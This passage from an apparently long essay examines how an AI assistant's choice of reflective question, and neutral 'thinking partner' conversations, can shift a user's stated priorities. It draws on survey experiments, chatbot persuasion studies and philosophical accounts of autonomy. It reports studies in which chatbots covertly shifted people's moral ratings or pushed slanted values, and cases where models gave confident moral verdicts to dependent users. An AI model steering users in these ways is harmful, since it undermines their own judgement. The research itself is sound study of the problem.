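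Identity cues therefore seem to influence what people say straight away more reliably than what they do later. Even the immediate effects vary with the person and the identity, and LeBoeuf and colleagues ran their experiments before preregistration was common in psychology. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* reports null results from an attempt to encourage honesty among taxpayers in Guatemala, which is another reason for caution about effects on behaviour. One version asked people to choose between "I am an honest taxpayer who declares truthfully" and "I am a busy taxpayer who declares quickly", and they could pick the honest option without paying any more tax.

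That is less reassuring for an assistant than for a government. A cue that changes only what voters say has no effect on the election. But if the assistant will lift the block on the user's phone when she says yes, such a cue determines whether the block is lifted.

### Identity cues from a chatbot

Experiments that change only the identity wording of a chatbot's questions seem to be rare. The closest recent ones use much stronger treatments.

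Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a major decision they hadn't made yet, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. Most then talked to AI-generated versions of themselves, 30 years older, with an aged photograph and a copy of their voice. Some met a future self who had taken one of the options, some met one for each option, and some also met one who had taken a new option the system suggested. A control group only did a guided exercise in imagining their futures.

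People who met one future self shifted towards that self's option more than the control group did. Those who met both shifted in both directions, and those who met a third were more likely to choose the new option. So a person's choice about her own life can depend on which version of herself she hears from. But each future self argued for its option, and the arguments might have been just as persuasive coming from a stranger. Researchers could test this by giving some participants the same arguments from an adviser who isn't presented as their future self.

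*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) varied group identity instead. In the study, 658 non-Latine white Americans exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model tried to persuade them to see Latine immigrants as fellow Americans, as both American and Latine, or as a separate group. A control group talked to it about technology.

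The first two conversations made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group and more willing to say they would act to support them. There was no significant direct effect on people's beliefs about diversity or on their behaviour, which included signing up for emails from organisations that help immigrants. As in the voter studies, stated intentions changed more clearly than behaviour. This is weaker evidence about reflective questions, because the model was openly arguing for a view and the identity involved was mainly someone else's.

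A chatbot's questions might also be harder to leave unanswered than a survey's. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent from a trial about reflection, notes that a chatbot visibly waits for a reply, and that declining to answer it feels like declining a person. If a user feels she has to answer, she may be less likely to say that the question addresses the wrong one of her identities.

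### Four questions about the same block

Suppose the user has asked her assistant to lift the block, and it replies with one of these questions:

| Question | Who it addresses | What it brings to mind | What a sincere yes leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does leaving the block on fit the plan you made?" | The planner | Lost evenings, the promise she made herself | Whether the plan allowed for a night like this |
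| "Do you want to be there for your friends?" | The friend | Unread messages, someone who may need her | Whether that requires the apps |
| "Do you want to be sharp at work tomorrow?" | The professional | The morning meeting, her last bad night | Whether half an hour would make any difference |
| "After the day you've had, would you like a break?" | The person tonight | Tiredness, boredom, how good it would feel | Whether she would approve of this kind of break |

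She could sincerely answer yes to all four without contradicting herself. Yet the first and third answers seem to support leaving the block on, while the second and fourth seem to support lifting it. If the assistant asks only one question and treats a yes as her decision, it has largely made the decision by choosing the question.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter under the weighted-average formula. Suppose that she would allow herself no minutes on the apps tonight as a planner, 20 as a friend, 10 as a professional and 90 as the person she is tonight. If all four roles have equal weight, she asks for 30 minutes. Now suppose a question raises one role's weight to 0.55 and leaves the others with 0.15 each. Without any change in her values, she asks for 18 minutes after the planner's question, 22 after the professional's, 26 after the friend's and 54 after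 the one about tonight.

Two of these roles are familiar from economics. The psychiatrist George Ainslie recounts that Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a "doer", who wants immediate gratification, and a "planner", who tries to keep the doer from giving in. Ainslie's own explanation is that people discount a reward steeply when it is only slightly delayed, and less steeply as the delay grows. A common formula for this is:

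$$V = \frac{V_0}{1 + kD}$$

Here $V_0$ is what the reward would be worth immediately, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ measures impatience. Suppose scrolling is worth 10 to the user, feeling rested eight hours later is worth 16, and $k$ is 0.1 per hour. At eleven tonight, scrolling is worth 10 and feeling rested only 8.9, so she wants the apps. Two days earlier, the same two rewards were worth 1.7 and 2.4, so she wanted the block. Asking her what she would choose for an evening later this week would probably get the planner's answer again, even with no mention of a plan.

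### "Your true self" and "the person you want to be"

Some phrases favour one role without naming it. "Is this what your true self wants?" implies that one side of her is real and the others get in its way. She has just asked for her apps back, so the question suggests that her real self is the planner, not the person making that request. Nobody can check a claim about a true self, so the assistant would find it hard to notice that it had steered her.

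The question "Is this what the person you want to be would do?" is more transparent, because it is explicitly about an ideal. But people tend to imagine an ideal self who is more disciplined than they are, and some of that discipline may come from what other people admire. A user might truly want to be someone who reads in the evenings and still think it reasonable to take tonight off.

The phrase also works like "be a voter", since it turns one evening's choice into evidence about what kind of person she is. The assistant could ask whether she wants to be "someone who keeps promises to herself" or "someone who is there for her friends". Most people would say yes to either because both sound admirable, so her answer would mostly depend on which description the assistant had picked.

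An assistant can avoid much of this by not suggesting a role. "What matters to you about tonight?" lets her start from whichever role she likes. The question isn't perfectly neutral, since the word "tonight" makes her somewhat more likely to answer as someone tired and bored, and a chat about work five minutes earlier may already have brought her professional role to mind. But it favors any one role less than the other questions do, and her reply may show which role she is answering from.

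### Whether one self should decide

The planner has some claim to authority because she decided when nothing was tempting her and was thinking about a whole month of evenings. But she also knew less. She couldn't have known that a friend would fall ill, or how lonely a quiet week would feel, and she didn't have to bear the burden of the rule on the night. Always siding with her would mean a user could never learn from living with a plan.

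The person tonight, by contrast, knows exactly what the evening is like but may have trouble giving much weight to tomorrow. An interviewee in Time magazine, discussing products that people both want and want to avoid, asked whether the self that wants the product or the self that wants to avoid it decides what is rational. The interviewee thought the two needed some kind of dialogue.

The user will live with tonight's decision in several roles, so the seemingly fair rule that whoever lives with a choice should make it doesn't settle which role should decide. LeBoeuf and colleagues found that people were less satisfied with a choice when the identity salient afterwards differed from the one salient when they chose. If the user answers as a planner and leaves the block on, she may regret it when she thinks as a friend tomorrow, and if she answers as a friend, she may regret it at work. Her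 regret might then reflect only a change of role, not a bad choice, which limits what later satisfaction can reveal about whether a reflective question led someone astray.

Another possibility is that no single role has authority. Being a planner, a friend and an employee are all part of who she is, and her stance is how she ranks these roles, including when one should give way to another. This fits how people often talk about hard choices ("I care about my job, but my family comes first"). It also explains how she can sincerely say yes to all four questions and still be undecided, because she can answer each one without comparing the roles. Philosophers have more developed accounts of which desires count as a person's own, and they disagree about whether a ranking like this is enough to settle that.

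However, her ranking may also depend on her state of mind. If the assistant has just asked about her plan, she may answer as a planner and rank that role first. Mentioning all the roles together should help, just as considering all ten of her reasons would remove the effect of wording in Zaller and Feldman's model. The assistant might say, "You set this block to protect your evenings, you're tired, you've got work tomorrow, and your friend has been trying to reach you. Which of those matters most tonight?" The order of the list and anything the assistant leaves out could still influence her.

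She may not need a complete ranking of these identities, though. As a planner, she set the block because of endless feeds, not messages from a sick friend. As a friend, she has no interest in the feeds, and as a professional, she only needs to be asleep by midnight. All three identities could accept letting that friend's messages through and leaving everything else blocked. Only her self tonight loses anything, and the assistant can ask her directly whether she minds.

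## Conversations with a neutral AI thinking partner

An assistant could avoid picking a role for the user by letting her talk the decision through. A *thinking partner* is an AI model instructed to help a person reason without recommending an answer. Over a few messages, it could bring up her work, her sleep and her sick friend, and let her say what matters most, so no single question would decide the outcome. But the model still chooses what to raise and how long to dwell on it. Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 measured how conversations like this affect what people say they value or support.

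### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Rahman and colleagues gave 200 US adults three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone had been offered a better-paid, more senior job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived. In another, an 18-year-old wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old had agreed to rent a place two hours away, but his family relied on him for half the rent and most of a younger sibling's care. Each dilemma set a person's own interests against their ties to others, and a sensible adviser could have taken either side.

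Participants read each dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and then answered a questionnaire about their own values. They had no AI help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 50 people talked with ChatGPT before writing, 50 with Claude and 50 with Gemini, while a control group of 50 read a fixed text on the same screen.

Every conversation opened with the same ready-made message, which asked what was worth weighing, and participants then typed whatever they liked. They could move on after sending five messages or ten minutes into the conversation. The prompt barred the models from recommending an action, arguing for a value or settling the dilemma, and it didn't name any values. The control group's text came from the same three models but only restated the dilemma. Comparing the groups therefore removes the effects of reading AI-written text, giving advice and filling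 in the questionnaire.

### From ratings to a shift

The questionnaire, a version of Schwartz's, has 57 short portraits of people, and participants rate how much each one is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The researchers split the portraits into three sets of 19 so that nobody saw the same one twice, and varied which set came first. In a trial with 100 other people, scores from each set correlated between 0.88 and 0.97 with scores from the full questionnaire.

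Schwartz's values fall into four groups. Openness to change ($O$) covers independence, novelty and pleasure, and self-enhancement ($E$) covers achievement and power. Conservation ($C$) covers security, tradition and conformity, and self-transcendence ($T$) covers care for other people and the wider world. Openness and self-enhancement make up a person's *personal focus*, while conservation and self-transcendence make up their *social focus*. The main score is the difference between the two, with each group weighted by its number of portraits:

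$$P = \frac{4O + 3E}{7} - \frac{5C + 5T}{10}$$

Suppose someone's average ratings are 4.5 for openness, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4 for conservation and 5 for self-transcendence. Her personal focus is 4.07 and her social focus 4.5, so $P$ is −0.43. If she then rates each of the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher, $P$ rises to zero. Rating every portrait one point higher would leave $P$ unchanged, so the score measures her relative priorities regardless of how high her ratings are overall.

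Scores might drift over the session even without a conversation, so the researchers subtracted the control group's change from each chat group's change:

$$\tau = (P_{\text{chat},2} - P_{\text{chat},1}) - (P_{\text{control},2} - P_{\text{control},1})$$

The numbers 1 and 2 stand for the first and second dilemmas. If a chat group went from −0.40 to 0.10 while the control group went from −0.40 to −0.30, $\tau$ would be 0.50 minus 0.10, or 0.40.

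### A shift towards personal focus

All four groups began slightly on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, all three chat groups had crossed to the personal side. Relative to the control group, the shift was 0.43 points with ChatGPT ($d$ = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude ($d$ = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini ($d$ = 0.37). The largest shift is about what we would see if everyone rated the three self-enhancement portraits one point higher. The effects are similar in size to those of earlier experiments designed to change people's values, though nobody had mentioned values here.

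Most of the shift came from self-enhancement. Measured against each person's average rating, it rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points more than in the control group. Its weight in the score is 3/7, so it contributed 0.23 to 0.25 points, more than half of the total shift with every model. Unadjusted ratings of self-transcendence fell by at most 0.20 points, so people mainly reported wanting success and influence more rather than caring less about others.

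By the end of the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08. That phase, which included a new dilemma, advice and a questionnaire, took people about six minutes.

The effect faded a little less than those figures suggest. Between the second and third questionnaires, the chat groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points, while the control group's rose by 0.11. About a third of the narrowing therefore came from the control group moving towards personal focus on its own. Perhaps giving advice on several such dilemmas gradually moves people that way, and the conversations only sped up the shift.

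Participants also rated the model they used on measures including likeability, intelligence, trustworthiness and quality. Seven such measures together explained 7.5% of the variation in how much people's scores changed, which could easily be chance. The control group liked its fixed text nearly as much as the others liked their conversations. An assistant therefore couldn't tell from a user's opinion of the conversation whether it had shifted her priorities.

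### What may have caused it

People in the chat groups spent a median of 3.7 minutes more on the second dilemma than those who read the fixed text, so the extra thinking time may have mattered more than anything the models wrote. A control group that spent those minutes making notes on its own would help settle this. Unlike the fixed text, the models could also bring up points that weren't in the dilemma.

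Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' own leanings contributed to the shift. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express the priorities of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, where people give more weight to autonomy and achievement. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction around Schwartz's circle, which is consistent with a shared leaning, but their shared prompt and opening message could also explain it. Any adviser, human or AI, who is asked what is worth weighing might begin with what the person in the dilemma stands to gain. The most direct check would be to measure how much of each conversation was about personal considerations and how much was about social ones, but the researchers don't report this.

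The conversations did affect the wording of the advice people wrote, which shared about 5 to 7 percentage points more of its distinct content words with the writer's own conversation than with someone else's conversation about the same dilemma with the same model. However, people who borrowed more words didn't shift their priorities further. The researchers didn't score which side the advice took, so it is unknown whether people whose priorities shifted were more likely to recommend taking the job.

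The dilemmas belonged to strangers, so the effect could be weaker or stronger when users discuss their own. A user deciding about her own evening has more at stake and may hold on to her priorities more firmly, but she may also talk for longer and reveal more about herself. The participants were all American, and newer models have since surpassed all three used.

### A chatbot or three written questions

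A conversation might do no more than a good list of questions would. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, compared the two in a study of 1,173 Americans. Each person read a short factual introduction to one of three policies and rated their agreement with that policy from 1 to 7. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and ending federal funding for public broadcasters.

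People were then split into three groups for seven minutes. One group talked with a chatbot modelled on Socratic dialogue, in which a questioner helps people examine their own thinking. A second group wrote answers to three fixed questions, which asked for their view and the main consideration behind it, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. The chatbot group saw the same questions on screen, so the main difference between these two groups was whether they got replies. A control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then rated the policy again and discussed it in groups of three.

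The chatbot's instructions were stricter about neutrality than most. It was told not to praise or criticise anyone's position, suggest that changing one's mind was a sign of good reflection, or keep asking for more reasons for the same view. It could offer one competing consideration, but not a series of objections.

| Seven minutes spent | Changed their rating | Moved between for, neutral and against | Average size of change |
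|---|---|---|---|
| Watching an unrelated video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.24 |
| Answering three fixed questions | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.30 |
| Talking with the chatbot | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.42 |

About one person in six gave a different rating after watching an irrelevant video for seven minutes, so more than half of the changes in the chatbot group would probably have happened without the conversation. Still, the conversation added about 13 percentage points to the share who changed their rating, compared with 6 for the fixed questions.

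People who answered the fixed questions rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video group did ($d$ = −0.20), and their opinions became slightly more extreme ($d$ = 0.14). The lower ratings seem to come from a question about what people didn't know. In the written answers, 41.7% of people admitted to a gap in their knowledge, compared with 21.5% in the conversations, where the chatbot raised the matter only when it seemed useful. In both groups, people who admitted a gap rated their understanding lower, and those lower ratings may well be accurate.

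Talking with the chatbot mostly changed how people saw their opponents. People who talked with it reported understanding the other side's reasons better than either of the other groups ($d$ of about 0.17), and felt more empathy for opponents than the group given fixed questions ($d$ = 0.15). These effects are small, and the researchers treat them as exploratory because they made 18 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. However, six were significant, while chance would produce about one.

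One Medicaid conversation looks like a case of completing a view. The participant began by supporting the work requirement, on the principle that people who want help from the government should contribute to society. Later they remarked that health is the greatest source of wealth. The chatbot asked how that fitted with the principle, and the participant noticed that the requirement was circular, since people need their health to work but would have to work to keep their health care. Their rating stayed at 5 after the conversation and fell to 4 after the group discussion. The principle and the remark about health were both the participant's own, though the chatbot put them side by side.

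By the end of the discussions, the three groups had moved by almost the same total amount (0.73 points with the chatbot, 0.76 with the fixed questions and 0.79 with the video), and in the same direction on average. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot only brought forward some rethinking that the discussion would have prompted anyway, and that it doesn't systematically steer people. The same AI model that had run the conversations also scored the arguments of participants who had used the chatbot higher than those of the video group ($d$ = 0.31), and human raters broadly agreed with its scores on a sample of messages.

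That conclusion is fair for average opinion on a policy. It is less reassuring about individuals, because the chatbot knew each person's starting rating and could have pushed people in opposite directions without changing the average. If it had mainly drawn people towards the middle, they should have ended up less extreme than the video group, and they didn't. But each person had only one conversation, so the experiment can't show whether a second, equally neutral one would have led them to the same new rating. Participants also had a ten-minute discussion with other people before their views had any consequences. If the user's assistant acts as soon as she replies, it acts at the point where the groups in this experiment differed most.

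### Chatbots that had a side

Researchers tested slanted AI partners before they tested neutral ones. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had people write with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Both the text people produced and the attitudes they reported afterwards leaned towards that side. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the slant was deliberate and language models have changed a lot since. Rahman and colleagues also describe a 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, in which most people didn't notice the influence and warnings didn't reduce it. An interactive assistant moved attitudes more than the same suggestions shown as plain text, which suggests that the exchange can matter as well as the content.

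A chatbot can be slanted even when it gives the same accurate facts as a neutral one. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three gave the same accurate facts, but one appealed to values that favour lower spending, another appealed to values that favour higher spending, and the third stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral group, people who talked to a slanted chatbot shifted their preferences towards the side it favoured. The groups may not have been fully comparable, because the researchers excluded 178 of the 514 people they recruited, many of whom had dropped out or sent too few messages.

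However, more than half of the liberals resisted the chatbot that favoured higher spending and held to their original position more strongly. A neutral thinking partner gives people much less to resist. If it has a leaning, they may be less able to notice and correct for it than they would be with an open opponent.

The effects of deliberate persuasion can also last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then secretly tried to lower ratings above the midpoint and raise those below it. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, the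 average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that had chatted with them about topics unrelated to morality.

Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them again, even without persuasion. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this drift could explain the change in ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. However, their control conversations were about other subjects, so the experiment shows what a persuasive chatbot can do, but not what a neutral conversation about the same act would have done.

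### Distorted value judgements in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a value judgement distorted when it is inauthentic to the person's own values. A transcript rarely reveals what those values are, so they measured the *potential* for distortion, by how far users handed their moral judgements over to the AI. Another Claude model rated each conversation on a four-level scale:

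| Level | What the conversation looks like |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for its opinion on values, but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks for moral verdicts, such as whether she is a good person |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgement and trusts only the AI's guidance |

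Severe cases were rare, making up between one in 10,000 and about one in 1,300 conversations, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 76,000 of them. In a typical case, the user kept asking whether she was in the wrong, and the AI gave confident verdicts on her partner's character or told her to leave. Users almost always asked for these judgements and seldom pushed back. Across all the kinds of distortion the researchers studied, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with fewer than 1% of those on software.

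The researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgement had clearly become distorted. But they could detect distortion only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation, and people who have adopted someone else's judgement usually feel that it is their own. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion got more approval than average. Ratings fell well below average only where users had shown signs of regret.

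These figures don't measure how often neutral conversations shift people's priorities. A good thinking partner belongs in the top row of this scale. Rahman and colleagues' prompt asked for almost exactly what that row describes, and their participants' priorities still shifted. Because the scale identifies users who stop judging for themselves, it would miss a user who judges for herself throughout, but from considerations that the AI happened to make prominent.

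### Changed values or active values

Rahman and colleagues distinguish a person's overall ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, from the values that are active during a particular judgement. They think the conversations changed only which values were active. The timing supports this, because people who had come to care more about success should still have cared more about it six minutes later. A brief rise in accessibility would produce the same pattern.

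A change in what is on someone's mind could affect her answers to a questionnaire about what kind of person she is, even though the portraits don't mention jobs or leases. To decide whether a portrait of an ambitious person is like her, she has to think of examples, and she has just spent ten minutes thinking about somebody's career. If Schwarz is right that people put attitudes together each time from whatever comes to mind, there may be no sharp line between this kind of change and a "change of values", which would be a change in what comes to mind that happens to last.

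The Hong Kong experiment and Rahman's study asked different things at follow-up, so comparing them doesn't establish that persuasion lasts and neutral conversation doesn't. The Hong Kong participants rated the same acts again two weeks later, so they could have remembered an argument about that very act, or their own last answer. Rahman's participants had moved on to a different dilemma. If they had gone back to the stepfather and the law degree, they might well have given the same advice as before, even with their general priorities back to normal. A study that asked people after a week about both their values and the dilemma they had discussed could show whether their advice persists when the change in their priorities doesn't.

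So the user's priorities may recover within minutes while her decision about the block stays the same. She would remember that she decided, and perhaps the reason she gave.

### Acting while the shift lasts

Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which the values active during a judgement best predicted people's choices. If that is right, a brief shift in values matters a great deal when it coincides with a decision. Suppose the thinking partner spends five minutes discussing what is at stake tonight with the user, and tomorrow's presentation starts to seem more important to her. She says to leave the block on. By the time she cares about her friend as much as usual again, the friend has gone to sleep without a reply.

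We can roughly estimate how many people might change their ranking of personal and social focus after a shift of this size. Suppose scores on the personal-versus-social scale follow a bell curve with an average of −0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.84, close to the figures at the start of the experiment. About 32 people in 100 then put personal focus first. Moving everyone up by 0.38 points, the average shift across the three models, raises that to 50, so at least 18 in 100 would rank the two differently just after the conversation. Not all of them would choose differently, since many decisions don't depend on this ranking, but an assistant that acted at once would be acting on the temporary ranking for each of them.

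The temporary ranking may be as good as the usual one, or better. Some people habitually put everyone else first, and a conversation that brings their own interests to mind for ten minutes may help them see a decision more clearly than they otherwise would. All three models also moved people in the same direction, and agreement between different fair ways of asking is a sign of a completed endorsement. The sign is weak here because the models shared instructions and an opening line, and may have learned similar leanings from similar training data. Conversations built on three different prompts would be better evidence.

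Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring a person's values before a conversation, separately from it, or again later, to distinguish her broader priorities from those the conversation has made prominent. The assistant could ask the user what she wants before they start talking, and mention it if she wants something different by the end. It could also let her do something unrelated for ten minutes and then ask again, if nothing is lost by waiting. But the early question could itself influence her, and the block stays on during a delay.

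A brief shift in a user's values could have longer effects if an AI assistant saves what it learns or if the user consults it before each decision. A saved note that she puts her career first would outlast the shift. If she talks to the same thinking partner before each difficult choice, she makes all of those choices within a few minutes of a conversation, so her usual values could have little influence on what she does even if they return every time.

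## Autonomy tests that ask what a person would endorse on reflection

When a ten-minute conversation changes the order of a user's priorities, but the old order soon returns, it is hard to say which order is her own. Philosophers of *autonomy*, a person's government of her own life, have proposed several tests of whether a desire is someone's own. Most of these tests depend on what she accepts, or would accept, on reflection, which is a problem if different ways of starting the reflection lead to different answers.

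### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt set the terms of the modern debate in his 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as scroll, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order one. Teaching notes from Pomona College quote his view that other species also have desires and make choices, but that forming second-order desires seems peculiar to humans. Frankfurt puts most weight on the *second-order volition*. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines this as wanting a particular desire to be your will, meaning the desire that succeeds in making you act.

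Frankfurt compared three people who are addicted to the same drug and take it. Only one takes it against his own will, because he hates his craving and doesn't want to act on it. Another is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

By Frankfurt's test, the user's wish to scroll is her own if she wants it to determine what she does tonight. But Frankfurt was describing attitudes that people already have. If she has never considered whether she wants the wish to determine what she does, she has no second-order volition either way, and her assistant's question may give her one.

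Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. If a person's desire to scroll doesn't show where she stands, it isn't obvious why her desire to have that desire would, and asking whether she endorses the second-order desire raises the same problem about a third-order one. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can end this regress by committing herself decisively. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, points out that higher-order desires can come from indoctrination and manipulation, so having them doesn't guarantee autonomy. The same worry applies to a decisive commitment that someone makes in reply to a well-chosen question.

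### Reflection and personal history

Gerald Dworkin tried to address manipulation directly with two conditions for autonomy, which Vice (1999) quotes in *Personal Autonomy*. The person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection (*authenticity*), and nothing may have influenced that identification in a way that makes it "alien to the individual" (*procedural independence*). Vice argues that someone can meet both conditions and still clearly lack autonomy. In his 1988 book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, Dworkin instead emphasized the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

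John Christman thinks the capacity to reflect is not enough for autonomy. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he argues that a person might be able to reflect, never do it, and go on acting on traits that she would reject if she did. His own accounts concern how a desire came about. Mele (1993) quotes the 1991 version in *History and Personal Autonomy*. In that version, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

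Christman later moved the test from the process to its result. Someone who thinks her parents were too strict but is content with how she turned out is still autonomous. *Alienation* counts against autonomy, and by this he means more than mild regret. An alienated person feels a desire as an outside constraint, is only half moved by it, and wants to get rid of it. His example is a revolutionary who has suppressed the memory of being kidnapped and tortured. If that history is the only reason for her devotion to the cause, and she would disown the devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous now, even if she never learns.

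In his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*, Christman asks whether a person would remain free of alienation through sustained reflection under a variety of conditions. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she need not be able to give up her deepest commitments or have other ways of life open to her. A life of unquestioned loyalty to a family or a faith can pass this test.

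Suppose the user learns that tonight's urge began with an email that the app sends to anyone who has been away for a week. She may feel that the company caused the urge and want to be rid of it. But perhaps she set the block the day after a colleague mocked her for always being on her phone, and when she realises how much that remark influenced her, she wants to be rid of the block. An assistant that mentions only one of these true histories is prompting her reflection, just as it would be if it mentioned her earlier self.

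### Valuing what one can fully imagine

David Lewis's theory is about value rather than autonomy, but it has a similar structure. *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains these terms. Valuing something means desiring to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we are fully acquainted with the thing in imagination. "We" covers whoever shares the disposition, which in the extreme case may be only the speaker.

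For the user, imaginative acquaintance would mean picturing the evening on the apps in detail, including the pleasant first fifteen minutes, the restlessness afterward and the next morning's alarm. She would then picture the evening without the apps just as fully. This is a better exercise than asking her what she wants, but she has to picture one evening first, and the mood it leaves her in could affect how she judges the other.

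### When fair prompts disagree

The difficulty can be put precisely. Let $F$ be the set of fair ways of prompting a person to reflect on some choice $D$. Each prompt $p$ in $F$ leads her to one of three verdicts, $v(p)$, which are endorse, reject and no verdict. The claim that she would endorse $D$ on reflection then comes out as follows:

$$
E(D)=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } v(p)=\text{endorse for every } p \text{ in } F\\ \text{false} & \text{if } v(p)\neq\text{endorse for every } p \text{ in } F\\ \text{unsettled} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
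$$

Here are four users who each ask to lift the same block, with three fair prompts apiece:

| The user | Reminded of the self who set the block | Asked about tonight | Asked about her friends | "She would endorse lifting it" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided weeks ago to allow no exceptions | Reject | Reject | Reject | False |
| Learned today that a sick friend can reach her only on these apps | Endorse | Endorse | Endorse | True |
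| Has never thought about exceptions | Reject | Endorse | Endorse | Unsettled |
| Is too tired to care much | Reject | No verdict | No verdict | False |

The case of the tired user shows why a test should record "no verdict" separately from endorsement and rejection. She does not endorse lifting the block under any fair prompt, so it is false that she would endorse it, but whether she would reject it is unsettled.

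The experiments on wording, order and identity suggest that many people resemble the user who has never thought about exceptions. Her answer depends on which fair prompt she is given, so even an observer who knew how she would respond to every such prompt couldn't say whether she would endorse lifting the block "on reflection". The phrase doesn't specify which reflection counts, and more data about her wouldn't settle that. Someone has to choose, and if the assistant does so by asking whichever question occurs to it, its choice of question also determines her answer.

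A test may also bring out something that wasn't there before it. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* describes a sorcerer who watches over a sturdy glass and makes it fragile at the instant someone is about to strike it. The glass would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile until then. Similarly, "She would say yes if asked" may be true only because being asked to reflect changes her.

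Lewis proposed a revised definition of fragility in 1997. Roughly, an object is fragile only if it has a property that, if retained, would help cause it to break when struck. Applied to people, the definition requires that a user's answer be produced by values she held before the question and still holds while answering. This rules out cases where the question implants a new value. It doesn't settle the case of a user who has never thought about exceptions, because her earlier values would produce her answer whichever way she answered.

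### Requiring every fair prompt to agree

One option is to count a choice as endorsed only when every fair prompt leads to endorsement. An assistant that followed this rule would rarely credit a user with a view it had created, but it would also rarely credit her with any view at all. Suppose she is firm enough that each fair prompt has a 95% chance of bringing out the same answer, independently of the others. The chance that ten prompts all bring it out is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, and for twenty prompts it is about 36%. Adding a prompt to $F$ can turn a settled verdict into an unsettled one but never the reverse, so someone who kept adding fair prompts could unsettle almost any verdict.

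Requiring endorsement under a majority of prompts instead makes the result depend on how we count prompts. The user who has never thought about exceptions endorses lifting the block under two of three prompts. If we add two rewordings of the prompt that mentions her earlier self, and she responds to them as she did to the original, she rejects lifting it under three of five, even though nothing about her has changed.

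Any such rule also needs an account of which prompts are fair. A fair prompt mustn't push her towards one answer. To know whether a prompt does, we have to compare her answer with the one she would have given otherwise. But she would have given that answer in reply to some other prompt, and we would then need to know whether that prompt was fair. Letting her decide which prompts are fair leads to the same problem, because if the assistant asks, "Is it fair to remind you why you set this block?", her reply may depend on how it worded the question.

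Christman stops the regress by looking at what caused the reflection instead of requiring a further endorsement of it. He says reflection doesn't count if it results from distorting factors that guarantee a particular outcome, such as drugs that destroy concentration, intimidation, or an education so narrow that a person never learns to raise questions. This seems right as far as it goes, but the three prompts in the table only make some answers more likely. Christman's condition therefore excludes the torturer and leaves all the assistant's ordinary questions in $F$, where they can still lead to conflicting answers.

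Christman's choice of non-alienation over endorsement helps more. The same user may give opposite verdicts on lifting the block, yet feel under every prompt that her wish to scroll is a normal part of her that she needn't disown. It can then be true that she would not be alienated from the wish, while it is unsettled whether she would endorse it. *Autonomous by Default* (Quante, 2013) criticises Christman for replacing identification with this weaker condition. The weakness matters here because the user probably isn't alienated from her wish to keep the block either, so the condition can't settle which wish the assistant should act on.

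### Choosing one ideal reflection

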